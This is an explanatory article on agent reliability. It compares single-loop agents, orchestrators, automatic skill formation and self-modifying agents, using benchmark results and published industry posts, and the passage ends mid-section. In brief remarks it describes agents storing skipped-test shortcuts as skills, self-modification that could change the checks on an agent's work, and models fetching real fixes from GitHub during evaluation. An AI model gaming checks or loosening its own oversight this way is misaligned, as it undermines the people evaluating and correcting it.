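# Self-modifying agents, orchestrators and automatic skill formation: does added complexity make agent systems less reliable?

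## The three mechanisms and the argument about complexity

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and chooses again until it judges the task finished. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompts and tools, carries out the actions and enforces any limits. Some agents consist of little more than this. Developers disagree about three additions to this basic design: an orchestrator that directs other agents, skills that the agent writes for itself, and the power to change its own instructions or code. Critics argue that each addition brings new ways to fail and makes the system harder to oversee, while defenders argue that checking, division of labour and learning make it more dependable.

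### From one loop to a system that changes itself

Suppose a web shop prints the wrong date on invoices for customers in Japan, and someone asks an agent to fix the bug. In the simplest design, the harness puts the bug report and descriptions of a few tools into the model's context (the text available to the model when it chooses its next action). The model calls the search tool to find the code that formats dates, and the harness runs the search and appends the result. The model opens a file, finds that the code never converts the server's time to the customer's, edits two lines and runs the tests. One test fails. The model reads the error message, corrects the edit, runs the tests again and stops. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, calls this alternation of reasoning and acting ReAct. He notes that its record is easy to read and audit, but that the loop can continue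 indefinitely without a limit on steps.

This is a single-agent system, however many tools it uses, because one model loop does all the reasoning in one context. An orchestrator instead divides the work among subagents. It reads the bug report and sends one subagent to find the faulty code, another to write the fix and another to review it, each in its own, shorter context. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement of this kind, with planner, retriever and verifier agents under an orchestrator, and points out that developers can then tune each agent separately. The reviewer has not seen the fixer's reasoning, which may make it a better judge of the result. But it also has only the information the orchestrator passed on. If the customer complained of a wrong date and the orchestrator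 wrote "wrong date format", the fixer can correct the format and the reviewer can approve the change while the date stays wrong. The messages between agents also use computation, called coordination overhead, that a single agent would have spent on the bug.

Automatic skill formation begins when the bug is fixed. The agent writes down a procedure, such as "for date bugs in this shop, check the time-zone conversion first and run the tests under Tokyo time", and the harness stores it and loads it when a similar report arrives. IBM's *ALTK Evolve*, a product built on this idea, extracts candidate rules from the record of each task, scores them for frequency, impact and confidence, keeps the useful ones, and inserts those relevant to a new task. IBM reports a gain of 8.9 percentage points on AppWorld, a benchmark of realistic multi-step tasks, and 14.2 on its hardest tasks, though these are a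 vendor's figures for its own product. The obvious danger is that the agent learns a bad lesson. If it once skipped a slow test without causing a problem, it may store that shortcut as a skill. Nowaczyk, who otherwise favours memory, warns that poorly governed stores tend to entrench early mistakes.

Self-modification is any lasting change that an agent makes to its own memory, skills, prompts, code or weights (the numbers in the model that are learned during training). Storing a skill is therefore a mild case of self-modification.

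| What changes | Example after the invoice bug | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note that the shop's server keeps universal time | Later tasks for which the harness retrieves the note |
| Skills | A procedure for date bugs, with a script that runs the tests in several time zones | Later tasks of the same kind |
| Prompts | A standing instruction to write a failing test before any edit | Every later task |
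| Harness code | A rewritten editing tool, or a new review step in the loop | Every later task, possibly including how the system checks the agent's work |
| Weights | Further training on records of successful fixes | Everything the model produces |

The order roughly reflects how much a change can affect and how hard it is to inspect and undo. Anyone can read a note and delete it. Changed code takes longer to review, but a developer can still compare the old version with the new one. Nobody can read changed weights line by line, although the developer can restore a saved copy. The order is only rough because a false note about where the shop keeps its customer records could do more damage than a harmless edit to the harness.

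The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, works at the level of the harness. Some systems also let the agent edit the procedure it uses to propose changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, calls these editable improvers. It concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but it does not find reliably accelerating improvement. A recent example, described in *Predict Before You Modify* (Zhao, 2026), forecasts how a proposed modification will affect each task before running the evaluation, then uses the outcome to correct its forecasting. The paper reports up to 46% higher average performance over generations than HyperAgents, the system it builds on, but this average does not show whether the system has become more reliable.

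### Reliability and average accuracy

In engineering, reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated runs and under changed conditions. Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. An erratic agent might have an 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task, while a steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. A benchmark that runs each task once would give both a score of about 80%.

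Two measures tell them apart. The name pass@k stands for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests, introduced the second measure. To estimate either one, an evaluator runs every task n times and counts its successes, c. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates are:

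- pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − the average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The erratic agent passes eight runs in a row with probability 0.8^8, or about 17%, while the steady agent does so on 80% of tasks. The ranking reverses on pass@8, where the erratic agent succeeds at least once on practically every task and the steady agent stays at 80%. The erratic agent is more useful if a good test suite can pick the working fix out of eight attempts. For issuing refunds with nobody watching, the steady agent is better because its owner can learn which requests it fails on and keep those away from it.

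Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result from τ-bench's retail tasks, where the 2024 model GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. The second figure would have been about 2% if every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if the model had been perfectly consistent. GPT-4o could therefore do some tasks reliably, but many others only some of the time. This inconsistency persists. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, and 31% all three times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) proposes sorting tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently and never.

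Repeated successes can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Raising the single-run success rate to the power k assumes that the runs are independent, but *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs may share a prompt template or cache state. Eight passes under one favourable prompt are therefore weaker evidence of reliability than eight passes under eight different prompts.

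Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a wider definition of reliability drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. It has four parts: consistency across runs, robustness to rephrased requests and failing tools, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (limits on how bad failures get). Their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on each task, which gives the erratic agent 0.36 and the steady agent 1. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. They found that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

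Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each benchmark, so their result shows that better models alone have not made agents reliable. They did not test whether a more elaborate harness would help or hurt. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that systems which act on the outside world or keep memory also need to be recoverable and governable. This comes close to what critics of complex agents mean by oversight, which is people's ability to see what a system did, find the cause of a failure, approve changes and undo them.

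### The case for simplicity

The case against added machinery rests on three premises.

1. Each added part can itself fail.
2. What the part catches or improves does not make up for what it breaks.
3. With more parts, the cause of a failure becomes harder to trace.

Nobody disputes that parts can fail, but this is as true of a test suite as of a team of subagents, so it doesn't show that added complexity makes a system less reliable. The argument depends on the empirical claim that an added part causes more failures than it fixes. Xian and colleagues ask whether the gain from several specialised agents outweighs the added failures from miscoordination, a question they trace back to research on multi-agent systems in the 1990s. The premise about tracing failures is independent of the other two, because a system could succeed more often than a plain loop and still leave its owner unable to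 explain the failures that remain.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on all three mechanisms in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They collected 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and had a language model read each one in full to find where the fault entered and what happened to it. Some of the added parts failed in ways that a single agent cannot. In 10 of 59 runs of CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a group of experts, the manager gave the group a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the experts never saw the real question. A related worry is that one agent's mistake spreads to the others, which controlled comparisons of multi-agent designs measure as error amplification.

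The evidence that failures are hard to trace is even stronger. Faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the larger of the two collections, and surfaced much later. In 37 of 88 runs, the fault came before the step human annotators had marked as decisive. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a coder and other subagents. In 26 of 58 failed runs, the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator, and in 25 of these the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. This count comes from a plain text search, whereas most of the other numbers depend on the annotating model's judgement.

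The study provides weaker evidence than it appears to on whether added components cause more failures than they prevent. Its sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any run that a built-in check rescued. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the sampled runs, and none of the responses fully removed the error, but this doesn't show how often such checks succeed overall. Most of the faults also didn't come from dividing work among agents: 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% were fabrications, both of which also occur with a single agent. Only 8% were annotated as coordination faults.

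### The case for architecture

Nowaczyk takes the opposite view, that "reliability is, first and foremost, an architectural property". On his account, a capable model without the right structure around it will behave inconsistently and be hard to audit. He gives three reasons. Separate components confine a fault to where it arose, so a developer can strengthen the verifier without changing the planner. Strict interfaces turn the model's free-form text into commands that either pass validation or are rejected. Monitors, verifiers and supervisors stop a small error from leading to a hazardous sequence of actions.

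His running example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a vehicle fleet. When a vehicle overheats, the planner proposes a cause and a remedy, a verifier compares them with known failure modes, and a gateway tries the remedy in simulation. A supervisor authorises a reversible command to lower the vehicle's power only after these checks pass. If any check fails, the system takes no action and calls a person. A comparable design for the invoice bug would let the agent edit a copy of the shop's code, refuse any edit outside the relevant folder, and hold the fix back until the tests pass and a developer has seen it.

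The chapter reports no experiments, so it shows that such designs are sensible, but not that they work. Nowaczyk is candid about multi-agent systems, which critics distrust most. He lists runaway dialogues, agents that agree on a wrong answer, and errors that spread among agents as typical failures, and he recommends hard limits, permissions and isolation as remedies. Much of what he recommends is ordinary software that a defender of simple agents could accept, because a permission check, for example, cannot misread a bug report as a language model can.

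Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reliable. For Nowaczyk, a system that halts and asks for help has behaved reliably because its failure was contained, but on a benchmark the same halt scores zero. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how to build dependable systems out of undependable solvers, measures reliability only on the answers a system commits to and separately counts how often it commits. A cautious architecture can therefore raise its reliability by committing to fewer answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

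### When does an added verifier pay for itself?

Suppose that fixing a bug takes ten steps, that every step must be right, and that each has a 5% chance of going wrong. If the errors are independent, the fix succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Now add a verifier that looks at each step. Let e be the share of steps that go wrong without it, c the share of those errors that it catches and gets repaired, and s the share of all steps that were right until the verifier spoiled them. Spoiling is easy to picture: the reviewer objects to a correct two-line edit, and the fixer obligingly replaces it with a broken one. The error rate per step is then

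e(1 − c) + s

and the verifier helps only if this is less than e, that is, if s is less than c × e. With 5% errors and a verifier that catches 80% of them, the break-even lies at 0.8 × 5%, or 4%.

| Verifier | Error per step | Ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% |
| Catches 80% of errors, spoils nothing | 1% | 90% |
| Catches 80%, spoils 2% of steps | 3% | 74% |
| Catches 80%, spoils 4% of steps | 5% | 60% |
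| Catches 80%, spoils 5% of steps | 6% | 54% |

(If s counts spoiled steps as a share of the initially right steps alone, the break-even comes to 4.2%.)

So a verifier that catches four errors in five can still leave the system less reliable than having none. The break-even point also depends on the agent's error rate, so a verifier that helped last year's model may harm a more accurate one this year. If the agent errs on 1% of steps, it completes ten steps correctly 90% of the time without a verifier, and the same verifier can spoil at most 0.8% of steps before it lowers that rate. If it spoiled 2%, the success rate would fall to 80%.

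*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) proves a version of the same identity for a real system that flags and regenerates chemical claims. For molecular formulas, 22% of claims were wrong at first, the verifier flagged 82% of those, and regeneration repaired 97% of the flagged ones. The identity predicts a remaining error of 4.5%, and the measured error was about 4%. For formation energies, only 28% of the flagged claims were wrong, so most regenerations risked making a correct claim wrong.

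In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off on agents as they worked. They trained a small critic model to predict whether a run was about to fail. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or showed the agent a warning. The critic was an excellent predictor, with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it ranked a random failing case as riskier than a random successful one 94% of the time. Yet on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, intervening cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% even in the best setting. Another model, GLM-4.7, lost nothing in its best setting. The results differed because the two agents responded differently to being interrupted.

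Their break-even applies to whole runs. If an agent fails a share p of its tasks, and the critic rescues a share r of those failures but disrupts a share d of the successes, the critic helps only when p exceeds d/(r + d). On ALFWorld, a simulated household, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed 89% of a pilot set of tasks, so it had few successes to disrupt, and the critic did help, by 2.8 points on the full benchmark.

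A verifier's mistakes probably do the most harm, however, when it interrupts an agent mid-task. A gate at the end accepts a finished answer or sends the agent back for a fresh attempt, so when it rejects good work, it mostly just wastes an attempt. Aksu shows that such a gate multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the rate at which it accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If an agent's fixes are right 60% of the time, and the tests accept 95% of right fixes and 10% of wrong ones, the odds rise from 1.5 to 14.25, and 93% of accepted fixes are right. A gate that accepts right and wrong answers equally often adds cost without improving the odds.

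### What the arithmetic assumes

The 60% figure assumes that the steps fail independently. Aksu gives limits for the case where they don't. With ten steps that are each right 95% of the time, the whole task could succeed anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time. The 60% figure also leaves out recovery, so it is too low for an agent that notices and fixes its own bad edit two steps later.

Dependence between errors also affects the verifier and can overturn the 4% break-even. Suppose the agent misreads one bug report in twenty and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other nineteen. Its error rate per step is still 5%, but its ten-step runs now succeed 95% of the time. Now add a verifier that spoils 2% of right steps at random, which is below the break-even. Only 82% of the good runs survive ten such steps, so even if the verifier rescued every misread report, overall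 success would fall from 95% to 83%. The verifier does harm here because its random errors fall mostly on runs that would have succeeded without it. Wang and colleagues found early faults, often a wrong assumption carried forward to the end, which suggests that errors in real runs also tend to be concentrated.

Developers also can't assume that each added verifier will catch the same share of the remaining errors. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the fixer and reads the same misleading summary of the bug is likely to miss the same mistake. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) had four verifiers with deliberately different blind spots check each answer, and any one of them could reject it. The share of errors in the blind spot that slipped through fell from 76% to 40%, while simple multiplication predicted about 24%, and every query required four verifier calls. For the invoice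 bug, one test that prints an invoice under Tokyo time may be more useful than several more reviews of the code, because it provides a fact that none of the agents had.

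## Minimal coding agents as a test of elaborate designs

An agent with a planner, a critic and a debugger calls its model many times on each task, and extra attempts alone can raise a score if a test identifies correct answers. So when an elaborate agent beats a single model call, the extra attempts may explain the whole gain. A fair comparison requires a simple agent with the same model and tests and roughly the same budget.

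### Asking again

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made this comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. They took three published agents. Reflexion has the model write down why its code failed before it tries again, LDB steps through the running code to find the bug, and LATS searches a tree of alternative solutions. The simple baselines were:

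- **Retry:** ask the same model again, up to five attempts in all, until the code passes the example tests.
- **Warming:** do the same, but raise the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) from 0 to 0.5 along the way.
- **Escalation:** start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

| Agent | Mean accuracy | Range over five runs | Cost of all 164 problems |
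|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |

Warming did as well as the best elaborate agent for well under half the cost. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and did not clearly beat a single GPT-4 call. The simple baselines' scores also varied less between runs. Retry and warming each varied by less than two points and LATS by nine, though five runs are too few to support a firm conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared its agent with any of these baselines on HumanEval.

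HumanEval favors retrying, because GPT-4 already solves about nine in ten of its problems and the problems come with example tests. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and reflection would help on harder tasks, and named SWE-bench as a benchmark where they might. Each SWE-bench problem pairs a real bug report or feature request from GitHub with the whole Python project it belongs to.

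### Agentless

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple design on those harder tasks. A fixed program calls the model in three stages. The model never chooses what to do next, so the system isn't strictly an agent.

1. **Locate.** The program shows the model the bug report and the project's file tree, and asks which files look suspicious. It adds files whose text resembles the report and keeps the top three. It then shows only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, and finally the full code of the few that the model picks out. The model names the places to edit, and the program samples this answer four times.
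2. **Repair.** For each of the four sets of locations, the model writes ten small patches, which makes 40 in all.
3. **Validate.** The model writes up to 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program runs them on the unrepaired code, discards any that fail to show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. It then discards patches that break existing behaviour or fail the new test, and submits the patch that occurs most often among the survivors.

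These are results from the same period on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems:

| System | Model | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.3% | $2.53 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |
| OpenDevin with CodeAct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| CodeR (closed source) | GPT-4 | 28.3% | $3.34 |
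| MentatBot (closed source) | GPT-4o | 38.0% | not published |
| CodeStory Aide (closed source) | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.0% | not published |

Agentless beat every open-source agent on the list. Eight closed products scored higher, although one was built on an earlier version of Agentless. The closed agents had a particular advantage when the bug report didn't indicate where the fault was, presumably because an agent can keep searching after a wrong first guess.

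A good part of the system's lead over other open-source systems came from an added verifier, so the result isn't a win for having fewer parts. When Xia and colleagues chose among the 40 patches by majority vote alone, the system solved 77 problems. Running the project's existing tests raised this to 81, and adding tests written by the model raised it to 96. The model's tests were unreliable. It wrote a usable test for 213 problems, but the developers' own fix passed that test for only 94 of them. Such a test can still help because the program applies it to finished patches and ignores it if no patch passes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, still used a simplified version of the design with a later model.

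### A loop with only a command line

By 2025, developers were training models specifically to work as coding agents, and the team behind SWE-agent built mini-SWE-agent to find out how little harness such a model needs. It runs the basic agent loop with a single tool, the command line, and has no file editor, planner or reviewer. The agent itself is 100 lines of Python, according to the project's README as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, gives about 9,000 lines for the whole program, including supporting code.

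With Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems checked by human annotators. Anthropic had reported about 70% for the same model in its own unpublished harness. A year earlier, the more elaborate SWE-agent had solved 33.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the better model raised the score far more than the simpler harness lowered it. The benchmark's team reported that reproducing its results with the smaller GPT-5-mini costs $18, or under four cents a problem (SWE-bench, 2025). The team now runs every model in mini-SWE-agent when comparing models rather than harnesses.

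These scores are no longer conclusive, because the benchmark has turned out to be unsound. OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped recommending it in February 2026 (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these (about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems) had tests that reject correct fixes. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

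Training exposure is the more serious flaw when comparing harnesses. A model that memorized the fix in training does not need a search tool or a reviewer, so a minimal harness can look as good as an elaborate one for a reason that will not apply to new code. The same doubt applies to SWE-bench gains reported for self-modifying agents and multi-agent designs.

### One model in several harnesses

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent and in two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. The products add file and search tools, longer instructions and compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. They also repeated runs with the same model and harness, changing nothing, which most earlier comparisons had not done. They kept the agents offline because 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts in early runs with web access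 had fetched the real fix from GitHub.

On the 45 hardest problems of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median 13% of problems, the same as rerunning one harness. Swapping the model changed 26%. On the easier problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points averaged over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Models may remember fixes for these problems, which could hide a difference between harnesses, but Liu and Han also tested one model on spreadsheet editing and data analysis, and no harness consistently led there either.

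There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than both other harnesses on the easier problems, apparently because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. The missing prompt probably lowered Qwen's score by more than all of Claude Code's extra tools raised it. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard problems.

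The harnesses differed more in cost than in score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved problem cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, but Claude Code did not solve detectably more problems. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, the minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, used the most tokens and took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104. Liu and Han also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues of 35 consecutive releases of one harness on a fixed model, in which token use nearly doubled and the score did not significantly improve. This may be the most direct evidence against accumulated complexity, though it covers only one product.

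The gap is much bigger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through an interactive command line. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists GPT-5 at 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. These are leaderboard entries rather than results from a controlled experiment. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) held the task instructions and time limit fixed on a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench Pro. One of the harnesses it tested delegates to subagents, retries and verifies its work. Liu and Han report gaps there of 0 to 8 points over 50 tasks, with only the largest distinguishable from zero. Tokens per solved task differed 40-fold.

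Some of the widest score gaps between harnesses have little to do with how elaborate the harnesses are. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a small version of SWE-bench Verified fell from 68% to 34% when a general-purpose harness replaced SWE-agent, which was built for software work. In another study that Liu and Han describe, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A gap of 30 points can therefore come from connecting a harness badly, and readers can rarely tell from public data which component caused it.

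*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring reliability. The study tested each of four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2, and recorded separately whether each run solved its task and whether it ended normally with a result the benchmark could evaluate. The best harness changed with the model and the benchmark. For a single model, the harness that solved the most tasks was sometimes not the one whose runs most often ended normally, so a developer who picks a harness by its score may get more aborted runs.

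### Complexity or one well-chosen function?

The harness made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at about $19,000. With the model's reasoning switched off, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter without reasoning beat the Standard harness at maximum reasoning by 34 points.

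The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. OpenAI had already tried these two settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also suggest that the settings help.

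The gain seems to come much more from one well-chosen function, a memory of the model's own work, than from complexity as such. The adapter adds no subagents, reviewers or self-written skills. It still runs one model in one loop, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness removes something they have learned to rely on. A harness can be simple without doing this. For example, mini-SWE-agent keeps every command and its output until the model's context is full. Neither organisation reports a score with only one of the two settings switched on, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

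ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, since it tests every company's model under the same conditions. It also makes oversight easier, because a person can read the notes that the model carries from one move to the next. With the adapter, the next move depends partly on a reasoning state that ARC Prize cannot see.

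## Cognition and Anthropic on dividing work between agents

In June 2025, two companies that sell AI agents published posts about multi-agent systems a day apart. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told developers not to build them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its own and reported that it did far better than a single agent. Both companies were writing about their own products, and neither ran an experiment that changed only the number of agents. They still describe similar problems, and Cognition has since revised its advice.

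### Parts that do not fit

Cognition co-founder Walden Yan made the company's case in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). He focuses on long-running agents, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows, and argues that their reliability depends mostly on whether the model has the right context each time it acts.

In his example, an orchestrator has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. It asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first subagent misreads its instructions and produces a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second produces a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

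Yan's first principle is to share context, by which he means the full record of what the other agents have seen and done. He thinks sending both subagents only the user's original request is not enough in a real product, where the user has often refined the request over several messages and the orchestrator has read files and made choices before dividing the work. Any of those details can change what a subtask means.

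The game can still go wrong when both subagents have that record. They know they are building Flappy Bird, but they work at the same time and cannot see each other's progress. Nobody specified a visual style, so each subagent picks one, and the bird and the background come out in different styles. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions give bad results. Sharing more context before the split cannot prevent such a conflict, because the agents haven't made the decisions yet.

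Yan concluded that developers should by default rule out any design that breaks either principle. The simplest design that satisfies both is a single agent that does one thing after another. It is slower, and on very long tasks it runs out of context. For those tasks, Cognition trained a small model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. Yan describes this compression as hard to get right. Like an orchestrator's instructions, such a summary can lose a detail, so using a single agent doesn't completely solve the problem.

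The essay contains no measurements, and the Flappy Bird failure is hypothetical. The closest thing to evidence is the experience many developers, including Cognition, had with splitting code edits between two models. In 2024 many models were bad at writing correctly formatted edits, so developers had a large model describe each change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description. By 2025 a single model usually did both jobs, but models had also become better at editing, so miscommunication may not be the only reason for the change.

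Yan did approve of one use of subagents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generally used subagents only to answer questions, not to write code, and never worked in parallel with them. This kept their searching out of the main agent's context. According to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, a write-up of an interview with Yan, even subagents that only read can return conflicting answers, which the main agent must then reconcile without having seen everything they saw. Yan also doubted that agents could settle conflicts by talking to each other. Engineers do so by keeping track of what their colleagues know, and he thought the models of 2025 were not yet good enough at keeping track of this.

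### Anthropic's research system

In *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Anthropic had itself advised developers to look for the simplest solution and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. It also described orchestrators as suited to tasks whose parts are hard to predict, such as code changes across many files and searches across many sources. Six months later, it was much more confident about using orchestrators for searches.

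Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the system behind Claude's Research feature, which works like this:

1. A lead agent, the orchestrator, analyses the user's question and makes a plan. It saves the plan outside its context, because the harness cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).
2. The lead agent starts several subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each a part of the question.
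3. Each subagent searches in its own context, judges what it finds and returns a condensed result.
4. The lead agent combines the results and starts more subagents if something is missing.
5. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. The gain is presumably relative, such as a rise from 40% to 76%, but the post gives neither the scores nor the number of questions. One question required finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent could divide such a list among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer.

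Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times the single agent's usage. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find information, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% gain may therefore come more from the extra tokens than from dividing the work, and experiments that give both systems the same number of tokens can settle this. Separate contexts still have an advantage of their own, because they let the system read more than would fit into one agent's context.

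Early versions of Anthropic's system had problems similar to those Yan described. The lead agent started 50 subagents for simple questions, and agents distracted each other with constant updates. When the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. In response, Anthropic had the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules to the prompts about how much effort to use, such as one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and more than ten subagents only for complex research.

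This is the same problem as the misread subtask in the Flappy Bird example, but it does less damage in research. Two subagents that run the same search waste tokens, and if their findings contradict each other, the lead agent can compare them before it writes anything. When two subagents write code on conflicting assumptions, the conflict is already in the code. Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction. It considers multi-agent systems a poor fit for work in which agents need a shared context or depend heavily on one another, and it says that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does. The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest, because Anthropic's research subagents only gather information and the lead agent decides what the answer will say. Controlled experiments have since tested how much the benefit of using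 multiple agents depends on the task.

Anthropic also reports that the extra agents made the system harder to oversee. Small changes to the lead agent changed the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools until they added full tracing of production runs. The lead agent had to wait for each batch of subagents to finish and could not correct one that had gone wrong. To avoid losing details when subagents report back, Anthropic suggests that they save some of their work to files and send the lead agent only a reference.

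The post also reports a mild form of self-modification. Anthropic had an agent try a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

### One agent writes

Ten months after his first essay, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that Cognition now runs multi-agent systems that work. He still objects to agents writing in parallel, and now recommends that only one agent write while the others contribute advice, criticism or information. He notes that well-known demonstrations in which many agents built a web browser or a compiler had a simple, checkable criterion for success, which most real software lacks. He describes three arrangements.

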